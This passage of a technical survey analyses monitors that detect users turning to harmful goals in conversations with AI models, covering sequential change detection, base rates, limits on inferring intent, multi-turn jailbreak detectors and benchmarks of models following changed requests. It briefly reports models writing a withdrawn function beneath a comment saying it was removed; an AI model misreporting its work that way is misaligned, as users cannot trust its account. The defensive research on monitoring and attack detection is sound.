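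The delay formula is only a guide at these lengths because Lorden's result describes what happens as *γ* grows without limit. In the example with alarming and bland messages, eight alarming messages in a row bring the score to 8.8, just below the threshold, so a conversation of eight messages or fewer can't trigger an alarm. This limit can't be seen from the average delay of 60 turns. For short conversations, the share of changed conversations that would trigger an alarm before they end is a more useful measure than the average delay.

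The false-alarm limit also needs to be converted into a probability per conversation. If the monitor resets its score for each conversation, the probability of a false alarm within *n* messages is at most *n*/*γ*. Setting *γ* = 400 keeps this to at most 1% for four messages and lowers the threshold to 6.0, which the score for the four questions about phones still doesn't reach.

Follow-up questions cause the same difficulty for CUSUM as for the filter. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes a version for dependent observations, but this version would also need a model of whole conversations.

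### Why gradual drift takes longer

After a sudden change of goal, every message provides evidence at the full rate, but the first messages of a gradual change provide hardly any. Suppose the evidence per message rises from 0.1 to 1 nat in steps of 0.1 and then stays there. The expected total passes 9.21 nats at the fourteenth message, compared with the tenth after a sudden change. If the evidence instead starts at 0.01 nats and rises in steps of 0.01, it takes 43 messages.

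A detector built for sudden changes does worse than this, because it compares each message with the final goal. In the example with alarming and bland messages, suppose the share of alarming messages rises from 10% to 30% by one percentage point per turn. Messages don't raise the score on average until the share reaches about 19%, so the first eight lower it on average, even though the user has already begun to change.

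Statisticians have developed detectors for changes that unfold over time, but these require more computation or more knowledge of how the change unfolds. Xie and colleagues describe versions of CUSUM for changes that arrive in phases of unknown length, each with its own distribution. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (2021) considers distributions that keep changing after the initial change. The detector then can't in general update its score from the previous score alone. It has to go back over earlier observations, which the paper limits to a recent window to keep the computation manageable. A monitor would also need to know what messages look like partway through a change of goal, and this probably varies from person to person.

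### The base-rate problem

The invented monitor described earlier had a precision of 14% when one conversation in 100 was harmful. If harm is much rarer, even a better monitor can have lower precision. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. In a million conversations, it flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 10,094 flags are correct, a precision of 0.94%. Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about systems that detect computer intrusions.

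Better recall would hardly help. Even if the monitor caught all 100 harmful conversations, only 0.99% of its flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct at 95% recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

A flag from this monitor has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.01 = 95, or 4.6 nats, while the odds against harm are 9,999 to 1, or 9.2 nats. The flag therefore provides about half the evidence needed to make harm as likely as not. A second check with the same rates would raise the precision to 47%, but only if its errors were independent of the first check's, and two monitors that read the same transcript will often misjudge the same frightened user.

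A monitor raises more false alarms if it treats ordinary changes of subject as changes of purpose. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,058 people to chat with AI models about tasks of their own choosing. They made a new request, unrelated to the one before, in 12.5% of their messages. That is far higher than any plausible rate of users turning to harm.

### A test on dialogues with scheduled changes

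Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, used CUSUM and other detectors to monitor the quality of a model's answers in 100-turn dialogues. The difficulty of the questions changed in some dialogues, but the user's intent did not change in any. In each dialogue, the user reported events, such as deliveries to a warehouse, and asked questions with exact answers. For each of three models, the difficulty changed at known turns in 18 dialogues and stayed the same in 12.

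The detectors first had to learn a baseline, which was impossible with the full conversation in the model's context because accuracy fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 after twenty turns, even when the questions stayed easy. Şenol therefore also ran the dialogues with a verified summary in place of the history, which prevented the drop and left only the scheduled changes to detect.

He developed rules on one model, GPT-4o-mini, and applied them unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. CUSUM on answer accuracy detected the change within 33 turns in 6 of 18 dialogues for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma. A threshold rule on logical coherence, which measures whether consecutive steps of the model's reasoning contradict each other, flagged 11 of the 18 for Llama and 16 for Gemma, but it also flagged 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues in which nothing had changed. Only the coherence rule could be used in a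 deployed system, because measuring accuracy requires the correct answers.

The monitor's design caused part of the failure. It averaged 20 turns at a time and then ignored its first 20 averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although two of the three schedules had their first change at turn 34. In a later audit, Şenol ran CUSUM on the unaveraged values. It detected 14 and 15 of the 18 changes using accuracy, but only 5 and 8 using coherence. The accuracy version also raised alarms in 3 of the 12 unchanged Llama dialogues.

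Another reason was a lack of data. In Şenol's simulations, a detector run on a single dialogue reached 80% detection only when accuracy dropped by about 0.5, while the real drops were between 0.1 and 0.3. Pooling six dialogues lowered the detectable drop to 0.2, but pooling depends on every dialogue changing at the same turn. Users change their goals at different times, if at all, so pooling their conversations would blur the change.

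The study also gives a formula by which a detector that raises no alarm in *n* unchanged dialogues could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), with 95% confidence. For 12 dialogues, this is 22%. By the same formula, showing that a monitor flags fewer than 1% of harmless conversations takes 299 of them without a false alarm. Showing a rate below one in 10,000, the rate needed according to the base-rate calculation, takes about 30,000.

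### Attacks, grooming and self-harm

*SafeDream* (2026) uses CUSUM to detect attempts to break down a model's safety training over several turns, a problem closer to intent. It converts each turn's risk score into log-odds, subtracts the average value for harmless conversations, and adds up the results with Page's rule. When the sum is high but still below the threshold, the system runs a further check before raising any alarm.

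This has the form of CUSUM but not all of its guarantees. In Page's rule, harmless messages lower the score on average. After SafeDream's subtraction, their average contribution is zero, so the score can drift up to the threshold by chance in a long harmless conversation, and ln *γ* is no longer the right threshold. The log-odds of a risk score also differ from a message's likelihood ratio. If each risk score already reflects the earlier turns, adding the scores counts the same evidence repeatedly.

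Other detectors use the same rule within a single text. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) runs CUSUM over the tokens of one prompt to detect a sustained rise in how unpredictable they are to a language model. Even a short prompt can supply dozens of observations this way, so delay matters less. But the detector responds to a kind of text that an attack produces, so it would not flag a user who asks about phones in ordinary sentences.

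Early risk detection involves a similar trade-off between speed and accuracy. A system reads a person's posts or messages in order and decides after each one whether it has enough evidence. Researchers have used this approach to detect signs of depression, anorexia and self-harm on social media, as well as online grooming. *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (2025) addresses grooming turn by turn.

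In these tasks, unlike in change detection, the person's goal is often fixed and only gradually becomes visible. Someone who starts a conversation to groom a child, for example, has that goal from the first message. The classical method for such cases is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. It adds up the same logarithms as CUSUM but never resets the sum to zero, and it has a second, lower threshold for concluding that the person is harmless. When observations are independent, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky explain.

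Thresholds of 4.6 and −3.0 are sufficient to limit false alarms to 1% and misses to 5%. The four questions alone total 3.40, which would leave the test undecided. If they came after the twenty harmless messages, the test would have cleared the user at the fifth message and stopped before reaching the questions. That is efficient if goals never change, but a monitor that has to allow for intent drift can't stop that early.

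## What can no monitor infer from a transcript?

If messages are even slightly more probable under one goal than another, a long enough conversation will distinguish the two. But some facts are not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of the observed kind would not determine them. If two explanations predict exactly the same data, no amount of that data can show which is true.

### Two worlds with the same messages

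A person asking about location sharing might want to track her partner, or she might fear that her partner is tracking her. We assume that she would send any given series of messages with the same probability in either case.

A monitor's input has the same distribution in both worlds, so its score does too, even if the scoring is partly random. If it flags 40% of the trackers, it also flags 40% of the frightened users. The argument doesn't depend on how the monitor works or how much computing power it has, so it applies to a keyword list, the largest language model and an experienced human reviewer.

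The monitor's belief can still be accurate. If one in ten people who write such messages is a tracker, the correct belief is a 10% chance that the user is one. Every message has a likelihood ratio of 1 between these two goals, so the belief stays at 10% and the monitor can't tell which users are trackers.

This failure may not be visible in a monitor's overall false-positive rate, which can be below 1% even if the monitor flags most frightened users as trackers. If frightened users account for one in 1,000 harmless conversations, a monitor that flags 80% of trackers must also flag 80% of these users, but this adds only 0.08 percentage points to its false-positive rate.

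### The highest possible recall

Two groups of real users rarely write in exactly the same way. The total variation distance, TV, measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to the same set of outcomes:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = max over all sets *A* of |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)| = ½ Σ |*P*(*m*) − *Q*(*m*)|

Here *P* is the distribution of transcripts from users with the harmful goal, *Q* is the distribution from harmless users, and the sum runs over all possible transcripts *m*. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no transcript can occur under both.

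A monitor with a fixed threshold divides all possible transcripts into those it flags and those it doesn't. Its recall is the probability that *P* assigns to the flagged set, and its false-positive rate is the probability that *Q* assigns to that set. The difference between them can't exceed the largest difference for any set, so

recall ≤ false-positive rate + TV(*P*, *Q*)

With a distance of 0.1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, recall is at most 11%. Suppose a tenth of trackers announce their aim in words that no harmless user would write, while the rest write exactly like harmless users. The distance is then 0.1. A monitor can catch that tenth without any false alarms, but it can only guess about the others. If it flags 1% of the remaining transcripts at random, its recall rises from 10% to 10.9%.

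In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) discuss the same bound for telling machine-written text from human writing, where it also limits the AUC to ½ + TV − TV²/2, or about 0.6 for a total variation distance of 0.1. They argue that detection can still be possible when the distance is small, contrary to what other researchers had concluded from this limit, because a detector often has many samples from one source, such as all the posts of a social media account. If the distributions differ at all, the distance between collections of independent samples approaches 1 as the collections grow.

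Their reply applies to conversations too, but most conversations end after a few turns. In the earlier example, 30% of messages from users with the harmful goal were alarming, compared with 10% from other users, so the distance for one message is 0.2. If the messages are independent, the distance rises to 0.32 for two messages, 0.52 for seven and 0.76 for twenty.

Even these distances overstate what a monitor can do when false alarms must be rare. With a single message, the best monitor with a 1% false-positive rate flags one in ten alarming messages. It catches 3% of users with the harmful goal, while the bound is 21%. With seven messages, the best monitor at that rate catches about 20%, while the bound is 53%. A monitor can reach the bound by flagging every transcript that is more probable under the harmful goal, but that may produce far too many false alarms.

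The distance between whole conversations is usually hard to calculate. Pinsker's inequality limits it using *D*, the Kullback-Leibler divergence in nats:

TV(*P*, *Q*) ≤ √(*D*/2)

The divergence adds up over turns. Seven turns at 0.001 nats each give 0.007 nats, so by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance is at most √0.0035, or about 0.059. At a 1% false-positive rate, recall is then at most about 7%, compared with about 4% for two turns. At the same false-positive rate and 0.001 nats per turn, a monitor cannot reach 80% recall in any conversation shorter than about 1,250 turns.

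*The Oversight Gap* (2026) applies the same mathematics to a different danger, the leak of one customer's private data into the answer to another customer's request. It measures a monitor by its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its recall and the share of harmless cases it lets through. No monitor that reads only a single request and response can exceed ½ + TV/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of request-response pairs with and without a leak. If TV is 0.1, the maximum is 0.55, so a monitor that scores 0.52 can be improved by at most 0.03. Any larger gain would require giving the monitor different information.

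Nobody knows this maximum for real conversations, because it depends on how people with each goal write. A successful test puts a lower bound on the distance. For example, a monitor with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, like the invented one described earlier, shows that the distance in its test collection is at least 0.75. If a monitor fails the test, the distance could still be large, because the monitor may not have used all the evidence. A large distance in a test collection also doesn't guarantee a large distance in real use, particularly if language models wrote the harmful dialogues and people wrote the harmless ones.

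### Why summaries and scores add no evidence

A monitor can process a transcript before judging it, for example by summarising each turn, converting the text to an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), or asking several language models for risk scores. No such processing can increase the distance between the two distributions, because processing data can't add information about whatever produced it. This result is called the data processing inequality.

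Any rule that uses a summary of the transcript is also a rule that uses the transcript, because it can be carried out by summarising the transcript and then applying the rule. The best rule based on the summary therefore can't beat the best rule based on the full transcript. Adding the summary to the transcript doesn't help either, since a rule that has the transcript can produce the summary itself. The same is true if the summary is made partly at random, provided that the randomness doesn't depend on the user's hidden goal.

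Processing can still help an actual monitor, because it is rarely the best possible one. A summary may bring together two remarks that a language model would otherwise overlook, and the average of five scores may be less erratic than a single score. These improvements bring the monitor closer to the limit of what can be inferred from the transcript, but they don't raise that limit.

A language model also uses information from its training that isn't in the transcript. It may have learned, for example, how people who fear a partner tend to describe their situation. This can improve its estimates of the two distributions, but it doesn't make the distributions differ more. If frightened users and trackers write in the same way, even a model with perfect estimates will give both the same score.

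The same kind of limit applies to several users at once. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a service can't tell from its records of requests whether separate users pool their answers.

### When did the harmful goal begin?

The four questions about location sharing, for example, don't show exactly when the user formed the goal of tracking her partner, if she did. Their likelihood ratios multiply to 30, so the transcript is 30 times as probable if she had that goal before she opened the chat as it would be if she were harmless. The ratio is the same if she formed the goal just before the first message. It is also the same if she formed it between the first and second messages, because the first question is equally probable under either goal.

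The table lists every possible history in the Bayesian filter, again with a 1% initial probability of the harmful goal. Percentages are rounded.

| When the harmful goal began | Likelihood relative to a harmless user | Probability at a 2% switch rate | Probability at a 0.2% switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 30 | 11% | 21% |
| Just before message 1 | 30 | 21% | 4% |
| Between messages 1 and 2 | 30 | 21% | 4% |
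| Between messages 2 and 3 | 15 | 10% | 2% |
| Between messages 3 and 4 | 5 | 3% | 1% |
| Never | 1 | 33% | 68% |

The transcript makes the later starting points less likely, but a monitor can't use it to distinguish among the first three histories. Their relative probabilities depend only on the assumed prior and switch rate.

A longer conversation wouldn't show when the user formed the harmful goal. In the simple filter, the probability of a message depends on her current goal, not on when she formed it. Once she has the harmful goal, each further message multiplies the first five rows by the same number, so their proportions stay the same.

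Records of many users would help only with a further assumption, such as a switch rate that is the same at every turn. A monitor could then estimate that rate from changes later in conversations, where the messages before and after a change do differ, and apply it to the first two turns. But people may be more likely to change their goals early, after the first surprising answer, and a monitor can't check this directly when the first message is uninformative.

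A real user might say that she has changed her mind. The simple filter cannot model such a statement, because the statement's probability depends on her past goals as well as her current one. The statement would be good evidence of intent drift if people always described their own history truthfully, but a user who wanted to track her partner all along could write the same sentence to appear less calculating.

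The distinction may not matter when deciding how to answer next, since the user now has the harmful goal in all three histories. It matters more when a company reviews what went wrong. The company should look at the assistant's replies if they led users to form harmful goals, but changing those replies wouldn't have prevented goals that users already had when the conversation began.

### One set of actions, many goals

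A monitor may also have a record of what a user does through an assistant's tools, but these actions don't determine the user's goal either. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer a person's reward function from their behaviour. A reward function gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person values it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified degeneracy as a key issue, meaning that any observed behaviour is optimal under a large set of reward functions.

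Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three reasons behaviour may not identify a single reward function. A constant reward is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Rescaling a reward function, for example by doubling every value, leaves the best behaviour unchanged. And two quite different reward functions can make the same actions optimal in the observed situation.

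The constant reward and the rescaling hardly matter to a monitor, which can reasonably assume that users want something and usually doesn't need to know the units in which they value it. But it is a serious problem when different rewards lead to the same action. As noted earlier, a tracker and a parent setting up a child's phone may both need to turn location sharing on. A frightened user would open the same settings to check whether it was already on, so opening them is sensible for all three.

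Watching the same person in another situation may separate such goals. If the phone displayed a permanent notice whenever sharing was on, the parent would probably not mind, while the tracker would have less reason to turn sharing on. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves a formal version of this idea. It assumes that people choose actions partly at random but favour better ones, in a way the observer can model. An observer who sees people act on the same reward in two sufficiently different environments can then recover that reward up to an added constant.

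These conditions rarely hold for a monitor. It usually sees a user in one situation, which it can't change at will, and it doesn't know exactly how randomly the user acts. The result also requires the reward to stay the same in both environments. If the user's goal changes between them, the observer may combine evidence about two goals and recover a reward that describes neither.

A monitor may not need to identify a user's goal exactly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) groups reward functions that a given kind of data can't distinguish, even in unlimited quantity, and considers how much ambiguity each application can tolerate. A monitor can accept a group that contains the goals of both the parent and someone who is merely curious, because it should treat these users alike. If the group also contains the tracker's goal, the monitor can't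 make the only distinction it needs.

### Preferences and irrationality

So far, the observer has known roughly how people turn goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's mistakes and biases. The observer sees only the behaviour, π = *p*(*R*), and has to infer both *R* and *p* from it.

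Their first theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. To prove it, they choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. The theorem holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so observing the person in more environments doesn't help. It does help in the result of Cao and colleagues, but that result assumes a particular kind of planner.

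An observer might hope to exclude such strange planners by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails, using the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation as the measure of simplicity. They give three explanations that are about as short as any can be:

- The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The person values exactly the actions they take, and always takes the most valued one.
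- The person dislikes exactly the actions they take, and always takes the most disliked one.

They also show that reversing both the reward and the planner hardly changes the length of the description. In the earlier example of a woman crossing a bridge, the observer concluded that she was probably going to the library because people prefer short routes. If she consistently did the opposite of what served her goals, the same steps would suggest that she wanted to avoid the library. The observer can't choose between these accounts by preferring the shorter description.

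The human explanation, by contrast, is probably long. It would have to specify each bias and its strength, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this and give qualitative arguments for it, but do not prove it. The results about short descriptions also depend on the programming language, because a contrived language could give the human explanation the shortest program. They apply to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, which is a mild condition.

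### Does this apply to conversation?

Users do more than act. They can state a goal, explain their reasons and correct a misunderstanding, so a transcript often contains evidence that a record of movements wouldn't. But the argument about planners carries over, because a monitor also has to know how people turn goals into words. Someone may write sincerely, evasively, as a joke or as research for a novel. If *c* stands for the manner of communication, the probability of a message under a goal is

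P(message | goal) = Σ P(message | goal, *c*) × P(*c* | goal)

The probability of a transcript given a goal is a sum over all the ways a user might communicate. It has no definite value without an assumption about how common each way is among users with that goal. If any goal can be paired with any way of communicating, then every goal fits every transcript.

How strongly a user's explanation counts as evidence of her goal depends on how often users with harmful goals lie. Suppose that 20% of frightened users write "I think he is tracking me", and that users who want to track someone ("trackers") write it only as part of a cover story. Of the trackers who use a cover story, 20% write the sentence. If one tracker in ten uses a cover story, 2% of all trackers write it. The likelihood ratio of tracker to frightened user is then 0.02/0.20 = 1/10, which is good evidence of a harmless goal. If every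 tracker uses a cover story, the ratio is 1 and the sentence is not evidence for either goal. The transcript contains the same words in both cases, so a monitor has to get the share of trackers who lie from another source.

People nevertheless judge each other's goals all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, which they call normative assumptions. They hope that a few such assumptions and enough data would make it possible to infer the rest. Anyone who reads a request for a vegan restaurant assumes that the user wants to eat there. This could be wrong, but an assistant that seriously considered that she might want to avoid all vegan food would be useless.

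Ordinary assumptions, for example that people take efficient routes or want to be understood, also helped a great deal in the maze experiments and dialogue systems described earlier. In most conversations with an assistant, it is probably safe to assume that users mean what they say and ask for things that help them.

The assumptions fail more often when they matter most, because a user with a harmful purpose may have a reason to mislead. Cultural differences can also cause errors. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study that found systematic differences between how Americans and Indians explain identical behaviour. A monitor built on one group's assumptions could confidently misjudge members of another.

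Even correct assumptions don't resolve the phone example. They rule out the user who wants nothing and the user who always acts against her own interests, but not the tracker or the frightened user, because both are behaving sensibly and neither has said anything untrue. Ordinary goals that lead to the same words therefore limit monitors more than the strange explanations that trouble philosophers do.

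### Evidence that could separate the goals

A monitor needs evidence that isn't computed from the transcript, and whose probability depends on the goal, to distinguish users who write alike but have different goals. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes the related point that different sources of data can complement each other and remove some of the ambiguity about a reward function. Getting evidence that separates these users usually requires letting the monitor observe more, rather than giving it a more powerful model.

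Such evidence could concern the person and their permissions. In the phone example, it would help to establish whose phone it is, who uses it and whether that person has agreed to share their location. Suppose a check fails for 70% of trackers and 20% of frightened users. Even if the two groups' transcripts have exactly the same distribution, adding the check result makes the distance between the groups 0.5. A monitor that flagged every failed check would catch 70% of trackers and also flag 20% of frightened users.

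However, checking who owns the phone may be misleading. An abuser who bought it and pays for the contract could pass the check, while the frightened person carrying it would fail. Consent distinguishes the two goals better than ownership does, but it is harder to verify, particularly if one partner can pressure the other into giving it.

The origin of a message or file can also matter. With a record that an instruction came from a web page and not from the user, a monitor could tell a prompt injection from a harmful request, even if the assistant did the same thing in response to both. Device or tool records can show what happened after the answer, such as whether the user turned location sharing off on her own phone or turned it on on someone else's. A report from the person affected could reveal the purpose of a conversation that looked harmless, but it would usually arrive too late to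 prevent the first harm.

Other conversations and accounts may contain evidence that one transcript lacks, if a service can correctly link them to the same user. A clarifying question or a request for credentials can produce new evidence during the conversation. The answer helps distinguish between possible goals only if people with different goals would answer differently, or if someone can check what they say.

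## How well do language models follow openly changed goals?

A monitor's task is easier when a user openly says that she has changed her mind. The monitor still has to work out which of her requests apply, but it doesn't have to judge whether she is hiding something. Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether assistants can keep track of which requests still apply. A simulated user changes a request in plain words, and the researchers check whether the assistant's final answer fits the latest version.

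The results matter for monitoring because many monitors are language models too. If a model loses track of a goal when the user announces every change, there is less reason to trust it to follow unannounced changes. But the scores measure whether the assistant completed the task, and an assistant can understand a request and still write faulty code. A monitor only has to judge the goal, often just as harmful or harmless, so it could do better than these scores suggest. Good scores can also mislead, because according to *Beyond Oracle Communication*, success rates alone would understate how strongly changes of intent disrupt the understanding between user and assistant.

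### A request edited over four turns

IntentFlux, the benchmark in *When Users Change Their Minds*, tests models on sets of goals that the user edits. An invented conversation shows how the edits work.

| Turn | Message | Edit | Goals afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write a checklist to find out who can see my iPhone's location. | None | checklist, iPhone |
| 2 | Cover my car's app as well. | Add | checklist, iPhone, car |
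| 3 | Sorry, I meant my Android phone. | Replace | checklist, Android, car |
| 4 | Leave out the car, I've sold it. | Delete | checklist, Android |

The correct answer is a checklist for an Android phone that leaves out the car. A model could get this wrong by still following the iPhone goal, which the user replaced, or the car goal, which she withdrew. IntentFlux kept a withdrawn goal only if obeying it would change the grade, so a model that still follows one loses credit.

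The user's purpose in this example, to find out who could see her location, never changed. Most edits in these benchmarks also leave the user's purpose unchanged. They test whether a model can keep track of changes to a request, which a monitor also needs to do, but not whether it would notice a user's goal becoming harmful.

### How much accuracy falls

IntentFlux uses existing problems with known graders, including programming, mathematics, database queries and tool use. In the main test, eight models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, attempted 125 tasks, once with the final request in a single message and once after a dialogue full of edits. They earned full credit on 58% to 64% of tasks with the single message, but on only 18% to 26% after the hardest dialogues. Length alone doesn't explain the drop, because one model did almost as well in equally long dialogues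 without edits as with a single message.

Tack and colleagues use a partially observable Markov decision process, the framework of the older dialogue systems, with the user's intent as the hidden state. They take an existing problem as the user's final request and invent earlier versions and related tasks that could have led to it. They grade only the last answer.

The study tested nine models with three kinds of change: the user reveals a detail, revises one, or switches to a related task. The table shows the percentage of problems that GPT 5.5 solved.

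| Changes during the conversation | Mathematics | Databases | Search | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single message) | 99 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Two details revealed later | 96 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Two details revised | 97 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Two task switches | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| Two of each | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

Some other models did far worse on software. GPT 5.1 solved 72% of these tasks from a single message and none after six changes. It often used up its limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly by searching through files, so its score is weak evidence about whether it understood the goal.

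TIDE-Bench, a database benchmark by Liu and colleagues, contains 514 conversations in which a user withdraws or replaces part of a request after seeing the first query. Across 12 models, the revised query was correct in 46% to 55% of cases. The benchmark has no score for the same revised requests asked directly, so we can't tell how much of the failure the change caused. In a separate data check, Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the original questions in a single message, and it answered only 51% correctly. Many of the failures may therefore come from hard queries.

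### Which changes cause the most errors?

Tack and colleagues conclude that task switches are the hardest kind of change. Their results for mathematics and databases support this, but their results for search don't. In search, GPT 5.5 lost 19 percentage points when the user revealed details gradually and only 3 when the user switched tasks. With 100 search problems and 50 software problems, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

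In TIDE-Bench, removing a condition was the hardest change for 10 of the 12 models. GPT-5.4 produced a correct query in 42% of these cases, compared with 62% when the user changed what the query should return. This is surprising, because removing a condition leaves the simplest query. Liu and colleagues think the difficulty is identifying which earlier condition the user is withdrawing.

IntentFlux shows that the harm from changing goals depends on the task. In a larger test of one model, the average score on a set of programming problems fell from 0.58 in the easiest dialogues to 0.27 in the hardest, while the score for tool calls rose slightly. IntentFlux doesn't separate the effects of adding, deleting and replacing goals.

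A change that the user considers and then rejects can also cause errors. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of the same 414 tasks across eight models. In every version, the user revealed the task over several turns. She continued without changes in the first, clarified a detail in the second, proposed a change and accepted it in the third, and proposed a change and rejected it in the fourth.

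| What the user did | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Continued without interruption | 55.4% |
| Clarified a detail | 51.0% |
| Proposed a change and accepted it | 49.9% |
| Proposed a change and rejected it | 47.4% |

A rejected proposal caused a larger loss than an accepted one, even though rejection leaves the task unchanged. Much of the loss also occurred when the user only clarified something, so the proposal itself accounts for a smaller part of it. The loss after a rejected proposal varied widely between models. By the benchmark's task counts, it was 2.2 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 18.6 for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model.

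### Do models cling to outdated goals?

Language models, especially small ones, sometimes cling to outdated content. Chen and colleagues looked at tasks that a model solved when the user simply continued but failed after a proposed change. When the change was rejected, 60% of these new failures contained the rejected proposal. When it was accepted, 31% contained the replaced requirement. This doesn't prove that the outdated content caused the errors, but it makes clinging a plausible explanation for many of them.

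*Dead text or binding clause?* (Zhu, 2026) isolated this behaviour in programming tasks where the user asked for several extra functions and later withdrew one of the requests. An 8-billion-parameter model still wrote the withdrawn function in 1% of cases when the user had asked for two extra functions, and in 40% when the user had asked for eight. Two stronger models never wrote it in about 600 attempts each.

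Models sometimes wrote a function the user no longer wanted, beneath a comment saying that they had removed it. A model can therefore describe the user's goal correctly and still ignore it when writing code. A monitor that only had to report the goal might have been right in such cases.

Clinging to old goals can't explain all the errors. In the IntentFlux dialogues that included a deletion, models often correctly left out the deleted goal but still failed. In tool calls, they commonly put a new value in the wrong place. Tack and colleagues found almost the opposite of clinging after a task switch. When the user made further changes, models had trouble combining them with details from before the switch that still applied.

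On TIDE-Bench, Liu and colleagues report recognition rates of at least 94.9% for retractions. Their test counts a retraction as recognised if the new query lacks at least one commitment from the model's previous query, so a model that removed the wrong condition would also pass. The high rates show that models rarely just repeated or extended their earlier query, but not that they understood the change.

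In one TIDE-Bench conversation, the user asks about coaches with disappointing seasons between 2000 and 2010, then asks for all years instead. Two models correctly removed the date limit, but their queries were still wrong because they kept an earlier misunderstanding and counted each coach's own wins and losses rather than the team's.

### Knowing the goal and acting on it

Tack and colleagues also ran a test closer to a monitor's task. After every turn of the mathematics conversations, they asked GPT 5.1 to state what the user currently wanted, and a separate model judged the answer. In conversations with two changes of the same kind, GPT 5.1 was right 98% of the time for revealed details and 96% for revised details, but only 82% for task switches. The test covers one model and one subject, and it doesn't examine why the user wants the calculation.

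IntentFlux tests the same distinction by giving the assistant the user's final goals. Qwen3.5-122B scored an average of 0.367 with the dialogue alone and 0.549 when the researchers added the exact final set of goals. It scored 0.778 when it received the final request in a single message instead. Adding the goals therefore closed about 44% of the gap between the dialogue-alone and single-message scores. The rest of the gap probably remained because the old dialogue was still in the model's input.

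### Which repairs worked?

The simplest fix is to restate the current request. In Tack and colleagues' database conversations with two task switches, restating the full request correctly at each turn raised GPT 5.5's score from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the request came in a single message. In an IntentFlux test where the assistant acted through tools, the drop in performance disappeared when the simulated user repeated the full final request at the end.

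A deployed system has no perfect record of the user's goals to restate, so it has to estimate them. IntentFlux introduces StateForge, a system in which a language model updates a list of current goals after every message, removing withdrawn goals and any conclusions that depended on them. The assistant receives the list before it answers. This raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467. In a separate run, however, StateForge scored 0.428, while two simpler kinds of recap with the same computing budget scored 0.403 and 0.441. These differences are too small to show that a structured list works better than an ordinary reminder.

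The tracker, the part of StateForge that most resembles a monitor, did about as well with 9 billion parameters as with 122 billion, but clearly worse with 2 or 4 billion. Training raised the smallest tracker's score from 0.266 to 0.445 in a different version of the test.

Zhu's repair also separates current requirements from old ones. It puts the requirements still in force into a single new instruction, so the model no longer has to work them out from the dialogue. With this repair, none of the 2,968 answers contained the withdrawn function, but the test program couldn't read the format of 7% to 11% of answers. A one-sentence note about the withdrawal required far fewer resources and removed about a third of the errors.

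Training the assistant itself has also helped. Tack and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B on mathematics conversations with changing requests, which raised its accuracy from 64% to 76% without reducing its score on single messages. Chen and colleagues gave models the whole dialogue and trained them to imitate copies of themselves that saw only the final request. Average accuracy across four models rose from 40.3% to 51.1%. After rejected proposals, however, this method did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy in mathematics fell from 38% to 23%. Liu and colleagues didn't test a way to fix the problem.

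### Three meanings of drift

These papers use "intent drift" to mean different things. Liu and colleagues use it for a user withdrawing or replacing part of a request. *When Users Change Their Minds* uses it for a model error in which the answer still reflects something the user has abandoned. *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* uses it for an assistant gradually moving away from what the user wants, which can happen even when each step looks correct and the user's goal has not changed.

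In the four-turn example, the user's instruction to leave out the car is drift in the first sense. Drift in the second sense occurs only if the assistant covers the car anyway. If the assistant instead started giving general advice about passwords, that would be drift in the third sense. None of these is a change in the user's purpose, so a detector that performs well on one of them may be useless for detecting that a user has turned to a harmful goal.

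### What a monitor should keep

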